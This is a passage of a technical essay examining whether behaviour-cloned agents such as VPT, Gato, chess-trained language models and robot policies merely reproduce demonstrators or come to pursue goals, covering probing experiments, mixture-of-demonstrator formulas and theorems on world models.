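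### How VPT got its labels

VPT, by contrast, learned from people. The internet has a huge amount of video of people playing *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a world made of blocks. The videos show the screen but not the player's key presses, so a cloning loss has no actions to predict.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this in steps. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*. This network predicts the action at each moment from the frames before and after it, and it got 90.6% of keypresses right on contractor play it had not trained on. They then gathered about 270,000 hours of video, filtered out clips with logos, webcam pictures or other game modes, and used the model to label the remaining 70,000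 hours or so. Finally, they trained a clone with half a billion parameters to predict those labels from only the current and past frames.

Seeing later frames makes the labelling much easier. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason, but predicting that swing in advance requires some idea of what the player is trying to do. Baker and colleagues write that a clone must infer intent from past observations, which amounts to expecting it to simulate a goal. They found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings, and that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough to train it.

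Before VPT, Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, recorded 95 hours of play on a shooting game's public servers and inferred the players' actions with handwritten rules, such as assuming that a player has fired if the ammunition count drops. They trained a clone on this data, then trained it further on a few hours of clean play by one strong player. It played about as well as the game's medium-difficulty bot. VPT inferred actions with a trained network instead of handwritten rules and used about 700 times as much video.

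### Copying a range of players

Players in the same situation do different things, and a clone has to reproduce that variety. Pearce and Zhu first trained their agent to output a mouse movement as a single number, with a penalty for the squared distance from the player's movement. When there were two ways to go, the agent aimed halfway between them, because the midpoint has the smallest average squared error. At our junction, a clone trained this way on an operator who turns left half the time and right half the time would drive straight into the wall. Pearce and Zhu fixed the problem by having the network choose among a set of separate mouse movements, each with its own probability.

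Baker and colleagues describe a related problem with the keyboard. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that decides on each key separately can do no better than press each of the four keys with probability 0.5. It produces one of the two human combinations only one time in eight ($2 \times 0.5^4$), and otherwise does something no player did. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues changed the network so that it chose among whole combinations of keys.

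Baker and colleagues' early clones also stood still far too much. People press nothing in 35% of frames, but the clones often did nothing in more than 95% of them. The team dealt with this by deleting idle frames from the training data. An agent that was after wood or tools would have had good reason to keep moving, so the idling is evidence against outcome-seeking in those early versions. The clones also failed to reproduce human behaviour, since no player idles that much.

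### Crafting tables

Copying can produce long, useful sequences of actions. Baker and colleagues let the finished clone play alone for an hour at a time, starting in a new world. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, which unlocks most of the game's other tools. A practised player needs about 50 seconds and 970 consecutive actions to get that far. Even a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a player pressing keys at random would almost never manage. The clone also swam, hunted animals, killed zombies and searched village chests.

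But the clone made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the contractors. An agent that was seeking a crafting table and could make one should have done so in most hours. The low rate is good evidence that the clone wasn't seeking crafting tables, but much weaker evidence that it lacked the skill to make them.

Suppose players make one table in each of 19 hours out of every 100, and spend the other hours exploring, building or using a table they made in an earlier video. An exact clone of these players would make 0.19 tables an hour, even if it could make one at any time. If it made one every hour, its loss would go up, as it did for the policy that turned left 99% of the time.

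Baker and colleagues' next experiment lets us check this explanation. From the videos they had already used, they picked about 3,000 hours that seemed to show the start of a new game, and trained the clone further on the first few minutes of each. This extra training used only a narrower mix of the old demonstrations, and the clone then made 2.5 times as many tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new skills. So the mix of players was part of the reason for the low score, but not all of it, because 2.5 times 0.19 is still less than a tenth of the contractors' rate.

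Training on a different set of recordings had a far bigger effect. Baker and colleagues had contractors spend ten minutes building a basic house from scratch, and after further training on about 420 hours of these recordings, the clone made 213 times as many crafting tables. It also began to make wooden and then stone tools, which it hadn't done before. The multiplier is hard to interpret because the paper's text doesn't give the hourly figure. Applied to the earlier rate of 0.19 tables an hour, it would mean about 40 an hour, more than seven times the contractors' normal rate. A player needs only one or two tables, so if the clone did make that many, it was repeating a step from the recordings long after it had stopped being useful.

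This experiment changed several things at once. The contractors' recordings included their true keypresses instead of guessed ones, and they came from the same version of the game that Baker and colleagues used for testing, so the images matched. That second difference may matter a lot. Of three clones of different sizes, the smallest predicted the internet videos worst but played best. After training on the house-building data, the largest was best at both prediction and play. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had become too tuned to the look of internet videos, and needed only a little training on the real game to use what they had learned.

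In both projects, loss was a poor guide to success. Reed and colleagues didn't report loss on held-out data because it tracked return badly on new tasks. Baker and colleagues found that the clone's loss on contractor play rose after the seventh pass through the data, although its play got no worse. We should therefore be careful about inferring what an agent is pursuing from its loss or its success alone.

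The crafting table would make a good test of goal pursuit because it is useful only as a step towards something else. Suppose the agent starts the game next to a finished table. A clone that reproduces behaviour would gather planks and make its own, as players in new worlds do, while a clone with a simulated goal, or one that seeks better tools for itself, would use the table already there. Baker and colleagues later trained VPT with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which changes what we should expect from this test.

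### Asking for a wooden pickaxe

One of Baker and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closest to a test of goals. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions of what players said as they played. Baker and colleagues trained a smaller clone further with these captions as an extra input, so that they could type in a sentence such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and see what it did.

Telling the VPT agent what it was going to do changed its behaviour to some extent. Told that it was going to explore, it travelled further, and told that it was going to collect seeds, chop wood or collect dirt, it collected more of each. But this didn't get it to gather flowers or hunt, and the sentence about making a house made no visible difference. When given the materials for a stone pickaxe and asked for a wooden one, which is weaker, it often made the stone one. "Video PreTraining" concludes that what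 players usually craft next mattered more than what the sentence asked for.

An agent seeking the requested result would have made the wooden pickaxe. This agent seems closer to behaviour reproduction, like the language model that kept fetching a useless key. But its choice also fits a simulated goal, because most players with those materials want the better tool. To separate the two explanations, we could make stone pickaxes break at the first blow, let the agent find this out, and offer it the same choice again. If it kept making stone pickaxes, that would be good evidence for behaviour reproduction.

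The captions would also let us change which player the policy predicts. We could give the clone a sentence only a beginner would say, such as "this is my first time playing", and leave everything else the same. If the clone simulates players and their goals, it should play worse, whereas an agent that wanted the tools for itself would have no reason to.

### Robot policies in 2026

Gato had to infer its task from a demonstration, while many current robot policies receive it as a written instruction. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes these vision–language–action policies, which use one network to turn camera images and the instruction into robot movements. One of them, OpenVLA, builds on two image networks that were pretrained on large collections of pictures before any training on robot data. One learned to match pictures with text, and the other supplies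 finer visual detail.

Gao and colleagues list demonstrations from many robots as one source of experience, along with practice in simulation and feedback from real attempts. This mix makes current scores harder to use as evidence about cloning than Gato's were. To credit imitation with a robot's success on an unfamiliar task, we need to know whether its developers also trained it on the results of its own attempts.

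The survey's running example is a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. At one point the gripper closes and misses the cup. Gao and colleagues use this to show that a failure can have many causes. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, its grip may be wrong for the shape, or it may have moved too late. The missed cup would also make a good test of whether a policy has a goal. A policy that reproduces behaviour would carry its empty gripper to the sink, while one with a goal of either kind would try again.

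Two things could spoil the test. If the demonstrators sometimes missed and tried again, the policy may have copied its second attempt from them. If the policy goes on to the sink, it may have a goal but be unable to tell that the cup is still on the table, since the gripper can close without holding anything. We would have to search the recordings for second attempts and make sure that the camera has a clear view of the gripper.

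## Whether predicting a goal-directed demonstrator requires representing the goal

The developers of VPT expected that a clone would have to infer what a player intends in order to predict what the player does next. The full argument from cloning to goal pursuit has four steps:

1. The demonstrator's actions depend on its goal.
2. A policy can reach a low log loss only by tracking whatever those actions depend on.
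3. So a good clone encodes the goal.
4. A policy that encodes a goal has that goal.

Each step holds under some conditions, and the last is the hardest to defend.

### Where a goal affects actions

A demonstrator's goal affects its actions only where different goals call for different moves. An operator steering a robot down a straight corridor drives forward whichever dock is the destination, so knowing the destination doesn't help predict the next move. Some demonstrators also act with little regard to any goal. An operator who has driven one route for years may turn left out of habit, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Recordings of that operator give little evidence of a goal, because the operator would have turned left even with a different one.

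### Eight docks and three bits

Suppose the building now has eight docks. On each trip, the operator first drives the robot to whichever of eight shelves has the same number as the dock where the trip will end. The robot then goes down a long corridor to a hub with eight doors, one for each dock. The shelves can't be seen from the hub, which looks the same on every trip. The recordings contain equal numbers of trips to each dock.

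A clone that keeps the shelf number in memory can give the right door a probability of 1, so its log loss at the hub is zero. A clone that ignores the early steps can do no better than give each door a probability of 1/8, which costs it $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. (Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. The coin toss at the original junction, with a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms, costs one bit.)

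In general, the most that a policy can save by using earlier steps $E$ to predict an action $A$ in state $S$ is the *conditional mutual information*,

$$I(A; E \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, E),$$

where $H$ is the average log loss of the best prediction that the given information allows. At the hub this is $3 - 0 = 3$ bits, which is the maximum for eight docks. If half of all trips end at dock 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven, a clone that ignores the shelf loses only 2.4 bits. If the shelf only narrows the choice down to two docks, remembering it saves 2 bits, and every policy loses the remaining one.

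In this building a low loss does require tracking the destination, but a real network may not get its loss that low. The version of Gato that ran the robot arm received only the current view, so it would have had the full 3 bits of extra loss at the hub however long it trained. A small network might also use its capacity for something else. Suppose the operator's unsteady hand adds 0.1 bits of loss for every policy on each of 100 steps, and the unpredictable choice of shelf adds another 3 bits in total. Failing to keep track of the shelf then raises the loss from 13 bits to 16, or from 0.13 to 0.16 per step, which a developer could easily overlook.

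If every recorded trip ends at the same dock, the network gains nothing at the hub from a separate variable for the destination. It can store "left at the junction", "door 5 at the hub" and "stop at the green light", with the dock's location spread across these habits. No single part of the network would represent the dock, so an engineer couldn't redirect the robot by editing one part. A separate variable could still be useful if the trips started from a thousand different squares, because one map and one destination take less storage than a thousand habits. But the cloning loss doesn't penalise storage, so any pressure towards the compact solution has to come from the network's limited size or from the training process.

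Even with eight docks, the clone can lower its loss only with information that identifies the destination. The rule "shelf 5, so door 5" provides all 3 bits of that information without representing dock 5 as a place to reach. If a pallet blocked door 5 and a passage led round from door 6, the rule wouldn't help the robot find the passage. A good clone therefore encodes the goal in the sense that we could work it out from the clone's internal state, but most people mean more than that by representing a goal.

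### Authors in an encyclopedia

The same reasoning applies to text, because the opening of a document often reveals what kind of person wrote it. Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the models' output.

Andreas's main demonstration is an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-authors believe one set of statements, B-authors believe a different set, and O-authors believe both, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author and 36% only with an O-author, close to the even mix in the training data. A simple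 classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-articles, 89% of the statements that followed were A-statements.

The type of author is like the shelf number here, because the network lowers its loss by inferring which type is writing. But these authors have no goals and list their beliefs at random.

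Andreas's evidence about intentions and desires comes from larger models. In one experiment he reviews, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive, and setting the neuron's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The answers clearly depended on who seemed to be giving them, but the network might have represented either the professor's wish to tell the truth or only the kind of answer that professors tend to give. Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and intention, useful for specific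 tasks.

### Theorems about world models

A second argument is that a policy may need an internal model of how the world works to do well in enough different situations, and that planning requires little more than such a model and a goal.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a decision maker with a known utility function in an environment whose variables an experimenter can change. The decision maker's policy is told what has changed and has to choose well without further training. Its *regret* is the best achievable expected utility minus its own. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such environments, anyone who knows the choices of a zero-regret policy under every such change can reconstruct all the causal relations that bear on the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that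 grows in proportion to the regret. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem holds for any method of training, so a clone could meet its conditions, but nothing in the cloning loss ensures that it does. The loss averages over recorded situations, while the theorem requires good decisions after every change in a very large set. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't change the environment in ways that affect the utility. This excludes a robot driving to a dock, though they expect their results to extend to such cases. More importantly, they define agents as systems that choose actions to achieve a desired outcome and would act differently if they knew the consequences had changed.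 The theorem therefore assumes that a system seeks outcomes, so it can't be used to determine whether a clone does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions to change the environment. Their policy receives a goal as an input. The goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the hub, then go through door 5", or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. Suppose the policy achieves every goal up to depth $n$ at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

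$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by having the policy choose between two goals. Suppose the floor is slippery, so the robot's left turn works only 90% of the time. One goal is to flash its light and then succeed on at most $k$ of its next ten left turns. The other is to sound its horn and then succeed on more than $k$. With $k = 8$, a competent robot sounds its horn, because it will succeed on more than eight turns with probability 0.74. With $k = 9$, the probability of succeeding on more than $k$ turns falls to 0.35, so it flashes its light. By raising $k$ until the robot switches, we learn that the turn works roughly nine times in ten.

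The accuracy depends heavily on the depth of the goals. For this turn and $\delta = 0.1$, the error could be as large as 0.45 if the policy is competent only up to depth 2, but is at most 0.03 if it is competent up to depth 201. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound can be recovered for policies that are competent only at goals they must achieve on the next step.

They also assume that the policy is deterministic and sees the whole state of the environment. The first assumption matters here because clones trained on log loss usually choose at random among several actions, as their demonstrators did. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For policies that act at random, he requires $\delta$ to be below one half. He also requires competence at far fewer goals than the original theorem's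 statement does.

A clone is unlikely to meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' result, because it would have to be competent at goals that no demonstrator pursued, such as succeeding on at most eight turns out of ten. Baker and colleagues' VPT clone, which often made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one, falls far short of that. The experimenter also supplies the goal, and Richens and colleagues recover a model of the world from a policy and its goals. Even if a clone met every condition, their result would show only that it contains knowledge of how the world responds. The term "world model" is also loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for both video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy that only outputs actions can count as containing one.

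### A chess model trained on game records

Theorems about ideal policies don't establish what prediction produces in practice. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The networks were trained only to predict the next character, with no rules, picture of the board or reward. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't reciting memorised games.

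Karvonen examined the networks with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. On 10,000 new games, probes on the larger network identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, although the training text contained no ratings. Probes can score well for uninteresting reasons (for example, at least half of the squares are always empty), so Karvonen ran the same probes on a network with random weights. There they reached 74.7% for the squares and 69.3% for the ratings.

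A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece from the network's internal activity, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses an internal board to choose its moves, it should then play as though the piece were gone. Across 5,000 positions, 92% of the edited network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with about 41% for the unedited network, which often moved the removed piece. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, but the result is good evidence that the network uses its internal board.

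Karvonen then did the same with skill. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the network played the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the larger network's win rate over 5,000 games, counting draws as half a win.

| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
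|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network played far worse after 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that it predicts weak play because random moves look like those of weak players, though unfamiliar positions may be part of the reason. His skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, and adding a skill vector to the network's activations recovered much of the lost strength, which unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain. A player trying to win would use all of its ability no matter who had made the opening moves. The network left some of its ability unused, which we would expect if it was simulating the players.

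Karvonen didn't look for a representation of wanting to win, and the model may not have a separate one. Nearly everyone on Lichess is trying to win, so the model may be able to predict moves without distinguishing that goal from others. Representing skill is more useful for prediction, because skill varies between players and their early moves reveal it. We could test this by adding games to the training data from a chess variant in which players try to lose all their pieces, then checking whether a probe can tell which aim the players have.

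### Looking for the goal inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues, whose language model sometimes went after a useless key, also searched the model's internal activity for the location of the goal square. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, isn't a pure clone, because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The researchers also stated the goal in its prompt. Still, the experiment shows how hard it is to establish that a network acts on a goal we can find inside it.

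Probes were trained to label each cell of the grid as goal, agent, wall or open space, using the model's activity just before it started to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe labelled only 39.1% of the cells correctly, while a small neural network got 75.7% right. The network identified between 83% and 99% of the goal cells, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position.

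Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this recovered map, including its misplaced goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

But of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, 61% to 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered, so it can't have relied on that map alone. Some of the matches in both comparisons are probably luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

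To test whether GPT-OSS-20B used the information the probes had found, Arghal and colleagues paired grids in which the goal or the agent was in a different position, so that the best moves differed too. They then copied the model's activity on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once did, but when the copied activity covers the whole grid, this is close to giving the model the other prompt. They interpret the results as a sign that the information is spread over many layers. In Karvonen's smaller chess network, by contrast, editing one well-chosen layer made 85.5% of the moves legal on the altered board. We therefore have good evidence that the chess network uses its internal representation of the board, but for GPT-OSS-20B we know only that a probe can roughly locate the goal.

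### Representing a goal and having it

Andreas makes a good case that if a clone encodes the demonstrator's goal and uses it to choose actions, it has that goal, at least for a while. He argues that when an internal variable affects a model's output the way a person's intention affects their actions, the model has goals in that context in the same sense as a robot's planning program. But he denies that the model as a whole has any intent, because his encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next. The goal belongs to whichever author the network is imitating, and can change when a new article begins.

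The clone simulates the demonstrator's goal without having it. A detective who predicts which house a burglar will break into next relies on a representation of his goal, but she doesn't want the silver. A clone is like a detective who has to carry out her own predictions, so it behaves like the demonstrator. Only cases such as the "no entry" sign or the unknown service lift reveal the difference between simulating the goal and having it.

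Engineers can build a system that does pursue the goals it infers. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent that first practises reaching goals it sets for itself, with no demonstrations and no rewards from outside. It then receives a single demonstration $\tau$, infers the demonstrator's goal $g$, and hands that goal to the policy that has practised reaching goals. The inference follows Bayes' rule:

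$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto \frac{P(g)}{Z_g}\, e^{R_g(\tau)},$$

where $P(g)$ is how likely the goal was beforehand and $R_g(\tau)$ is the total reward that the demonstration earns if $g$ is the goal. The term $Z_g$ is larger for goals that are easy to reach, so ending up somewhere easy counts as weaker evidence that the demonstrator wanted to be there. (One demonstration is still compatible with many goals.)

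Suppose this agent sees the operator's trip to the dock and then finds a pallet in the left corridor. If its practice covered the building well, it should take the long way round even if the operator would have given up, because the policy that drives it learned to reach places, not to copy operators. A clone has no separate policy for reaching places. Its loss favours using the goal only as far as the operator did, which includes giving up where the operator would have.

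## Cloning many demonstrators with different goals

If a clone follows its demonstrator's goal only as far as the demonstrator would, we need to know whose goal it follows when it has many demonstrators. Gato learned from hundreds of separately trained agents, VPT from many *Minecraft* players, and language models from the many people whose writing is online.

### The mixture formula

Suppose that several demonstrators made the recordings and nobody noted who made which. Demonstrator $i$ acts with probabilities $\pi_i$. The policy with the lowest log loss is then

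$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_i P(i \mid h)\, \pi_i(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history, meaning everything in the episode so far, including the current state. The clone's policy is an average of the demonstrators' policies, and each one's weight is the probability that it is the one acting, given the history. If all the demonstrators start from the same situations, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$P(i \mid h) \propto P(i) \prod_t \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t).$$

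We multiply demonstrator $i$'s share of the recordings, $P(i)$, by the probability that $i$ would have taken each of the actions so far. We can leave out the world's responses because they are equally likely whichever demonstrator is acting.

A clone without memory conditions only on the current state $s$, so it weights demonstrator $i$'s policy by $P(i \mid s)$, the share of recorded visits to $s$ that came from that demonstrator. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) uses this memoryless case to design groups of policies that an observer can't usefully clone.

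*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to conversation. It averages over a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same person can count as a different demonstrator on different days.

### Two ways round a pallet

Suppose a corridor is five squares wide and a long pallet blocks the middle three. The recorded trips start equally often in front of each of those three squares. Wherever they start, half of the operators go round the left end and half go round the right, and each operator always uses the same end.

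At the middle square, a clone without memory goes left or right with equal probability. If it goes left, it reaches a square where three quarters of the recorded visits came from operators going left. Those operators passed through it from all three starting squares, while operators going right were there only if they started there. The clone therefore continues left with probability 0.75 and turns back with probability 0.25. No operator reversed, but a clone starting from the middle reverses at least once in a quarter of its trips and makes 2.67 sideways moves on average instead of 2.

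A clone with memory doesn't switch back and forth between directions. Once it has moved left, the weight on operators who go right falls to zero, so it keeps going left. It treats its own random move as evidence about which operator is in control. This does no harm here, but it can cause errors if the operators chose their direction for a reason the clone can't observe.

Averaged over the three starting squares, the dithering clone makes 2 sideways moves per trip, the same as the operators, so a developer who looked only at average trip length would miss this difference.

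Real robots can also have the problem that Pearce and Zhu had with mouse movements. A clone trained on squared error would steer between the two routes, straight at the pallet. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, built a policy that keeps the routes separate. It learns a small vocabulary of typical movements from the recordings. It then predicts a probability for each movement from recent observations, samples one, and adds a small correction.

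In a simulated kitchen with up to four tasks per run, Lee and colleagues' policy completed 3.66 tasks on average, while a plain clone completed 0.18. The gap was much smaller in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, where the policy scored 0.78 for overlap and the plain clone 0.65. The plain clone was also a simpler network, so its averaging of different actions may not explain the whole gap. The results show that a clone is more competent when it keeps several routes, but not whether it pursues the outcomes of those routes as goals.

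### Three groups and three fruits

Suppose three groups of equal size record themselves choosing between two pieces of fruit. Group 1 prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. Group 2 prefers bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Group 3 prefers cherries to apples and apples to bananas.

| Offer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Clone's first choice in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
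| Apple or banana | Apple | Banana | Apple | Apple, 2 times in 3 |
| Banana or cherry | Banana | Banana | Cherry | Banana, 2 times in 3 |
| Cherry or apple | Apple | Cherry | Cherry | Cherry, 2 times in 3 |

No single ranking fits the last column, because it would have to put apples above bananas, bananas above cherries, and cherries above apples. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero for every ranking of the three fruits, because the best-fitting noisy pursuer of any ranking picks either fruit on offer with equal probability.

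Within an episode, a clone with memory soon becomes consistent. If it takes an apple over a banana, that rules out group 2 and leaves the other two groups equally likely. If it then takes a banana over a cherry, only group 1 is left, and the clone chooses as group 1 would from then on. Two different offers are always enough to identify the group, after which the clone's goal-directedness towards that group's ranking is at its maximum. A clone without memory never settles on one ranking. If it gets each of the three offers once, its choices form a cycle in a third of episodes.

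Someone who watched one long episode of the clone with memory would reasonably conclude that it had a stable preference for apples. They would have to start a new episode to find out that the preference belonged to one of the groups it was copying.

### Experts with different priorities

Demonstrators often share goals but weigh them differently. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider two expert drivers, one who puts speed first and one who puts safety first. Each is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy could do better on one objective without doing worse on the other. A single model trained on both drivers' data drives fast in some states and cautiously in others. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that this behaviour doesn't maximise any coherent utility function that increases with both speed and safety.

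Suppose the fast driver scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the careful driver scores the reverse, and a moderate driver who isn't in the data would score 0.8 on both. A clone that averages the first two scores 0.5 on each, so the moderate driver beats it on both. A clone with memory could copy one driver for a whole trip and the other for the next. It would still average 0.5 on each measure, but each trip would make sense as the pursuit of one driver's priorities.

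Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a memoryless clone of pooled experts can do worse than another policy on every objective. In some environments, the gap on each objective is at least $\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is a third of the highest possible return, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, since rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1.

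Their solution is to train one policy per expert and compare the recordings state by state. Where two experts acted differently, each policy learns only from its own expert, and everywhere else it learns from all of them. This method requires labels showing which expert made which recording, but it saves data because experts with different priorities often act the same way. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that we can get from one Pareto-optimal policy to a neighbouring one by changing the action in one state at a time, and that every policy on the way is also Pareto-optimal. A clone of mixed experts may therefore seem to pursue a single goal in most states, so we should test it where the experts' priorities conflict.

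### Clones that outperform their demonstrators

The mixture formula can explain how a clone could play better than every player it had copied without trying to win, if the clone picks its actions at a low *temperature*. Lowering this setting makes a trained policy take its most probable action more often. At a temperature near zero, a clone of the operator who turned left at the junction eight times in ten would turn left every time and always reach the dock. If the operator had turned the wrong way eight times in ten, the same setting would send the robot to the storeroom every time.

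Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect in chess. They prove that a clone can't beat its best demonstrator if it samples from its learned probabilities unchanged. Its policy is an average of the demonstrators' policies, so its average reward is an average of theirs. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to be acting in every situation, and they leave other weightings to future work. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote, which removes the players' mistakes if they know roughly the right move but err in different ways.

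"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" describes networks with 50 million parameters, trained to predict the moves in Lichess games without being given ratings or rewards. Each network's training data excluded games by players rated above a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network was then rated over 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, while the one limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

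Zhang and colleagues think that stronger players vary less in their moves, so a vote has fewer mistakes to cancel out. Moves did vary less in the higher-rated data, but they could only measure this in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame. Lowering the temperature also raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain in winning chances averaged about 2 percentage points and was concentrated in a few positions, as we would expect if the vote mainly prevented blunders.

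Playing better than the demonstrators is therefore not evidence of outcome-seeking. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and do not claim to have evidence that such a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

A vote doesn't always produce sensible behaviour either. At a temperature near zero, the fruit clone starts every new episode by taking apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, or cherries over apples, depending on which two fruits are on offer. Its preferences are now consistently cyclic, whereas before they were cyclic only on average.

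### Could one goal emerge?

A single goal could emerge if most demonstrators share it. Suppose group 1 supplies 60% of the fruit recordings and the other two groups 20% each. Majorities now prefer apples to bananas (80%), bananas to cherries (80%) and apples to cherries (60%). At low temperature, the clone starts every episode with choices that fit group 1's ranking. A goal that all demonstrators share is even more robust, because it affects every term in the mixture. If no operator ever drives into a wall, an exact clone won't do so at any temperature.

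A network might also be too small, or have too little memory, to keep the groups apart. It would then follow one pooled policy in every episode. With three equal groups, though, that policy's preferences are circular, so a lack of capacity leads to a single goal only if the pooled choices happen to be consistent.

The main argument against a single goal is that merging the demonstrators raises the log loss. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) proves that one policy for all demonstrators has a higher loss than a model that tells them apart, unless their policies are identical. A clone with memory can get most of this advantage without demonstrator labels. In the example with three equal groups, a clone that ignores the history loses 0.92 bits on every choice, or 18.4 bits after 20 choices, while one that uses the history loses at most $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits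 over an episode of any length.

This gap grows with the length of the episode, so a clone is more likely to keep the goals separate when the recordings are long and the network is large. Even when group 1 supplies 60% of the data, the clone continues as group 2 if the history begins with a demonstrator choosing a banana over an apple. We can replace the goal by editing one line of the history, so the goal belongs to the demonstrator that the clone is simulating.

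### Language models as simulators

janus (2022) takes this view on a much larger scale in *Simulators*, an essay about models trained to predict text. It distinguishes the *simulator*, the trained network, from its *simulacra*, the characters and processes in the text it generates. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a person with plans and a falling rock. We don't attribute the person's plans to those laws. Similarly, a network can continue a villain's speech and then the hero's reply, although the two characters want opposite things.

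Janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any skill level up to the model's own limit. Better prediction needn't produce better agents, because a model that accurately predicts a weak player will play weakly, as Karvonen's chess network seemed to do. The network never acts on its own output during training, so training doesn't push it to favour a continuation because of what would follow.

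The essay also argues that "behaviour cloning" is too narrow a name, because it suggests a single demonstrator or a fixed set of them. Most prompts never appeared in the training data, and the text changes with every word the model adds. In terms of our formula, the network has to predict what some demonstrator would do in a history that none of them faced. We can't tell from the formula how well it does this.

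Kang and colleagues tested whether language models behave like mixtures of people. They compared several open models before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. They gave both versions real conversations and measured the log loss on what the person said next. A model that matches the distribution of human replies should assign about the same probability to a real reply as to its own. The pretrained versions came close to this, but the tuned versions assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to the human ones.

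### Training towards one character

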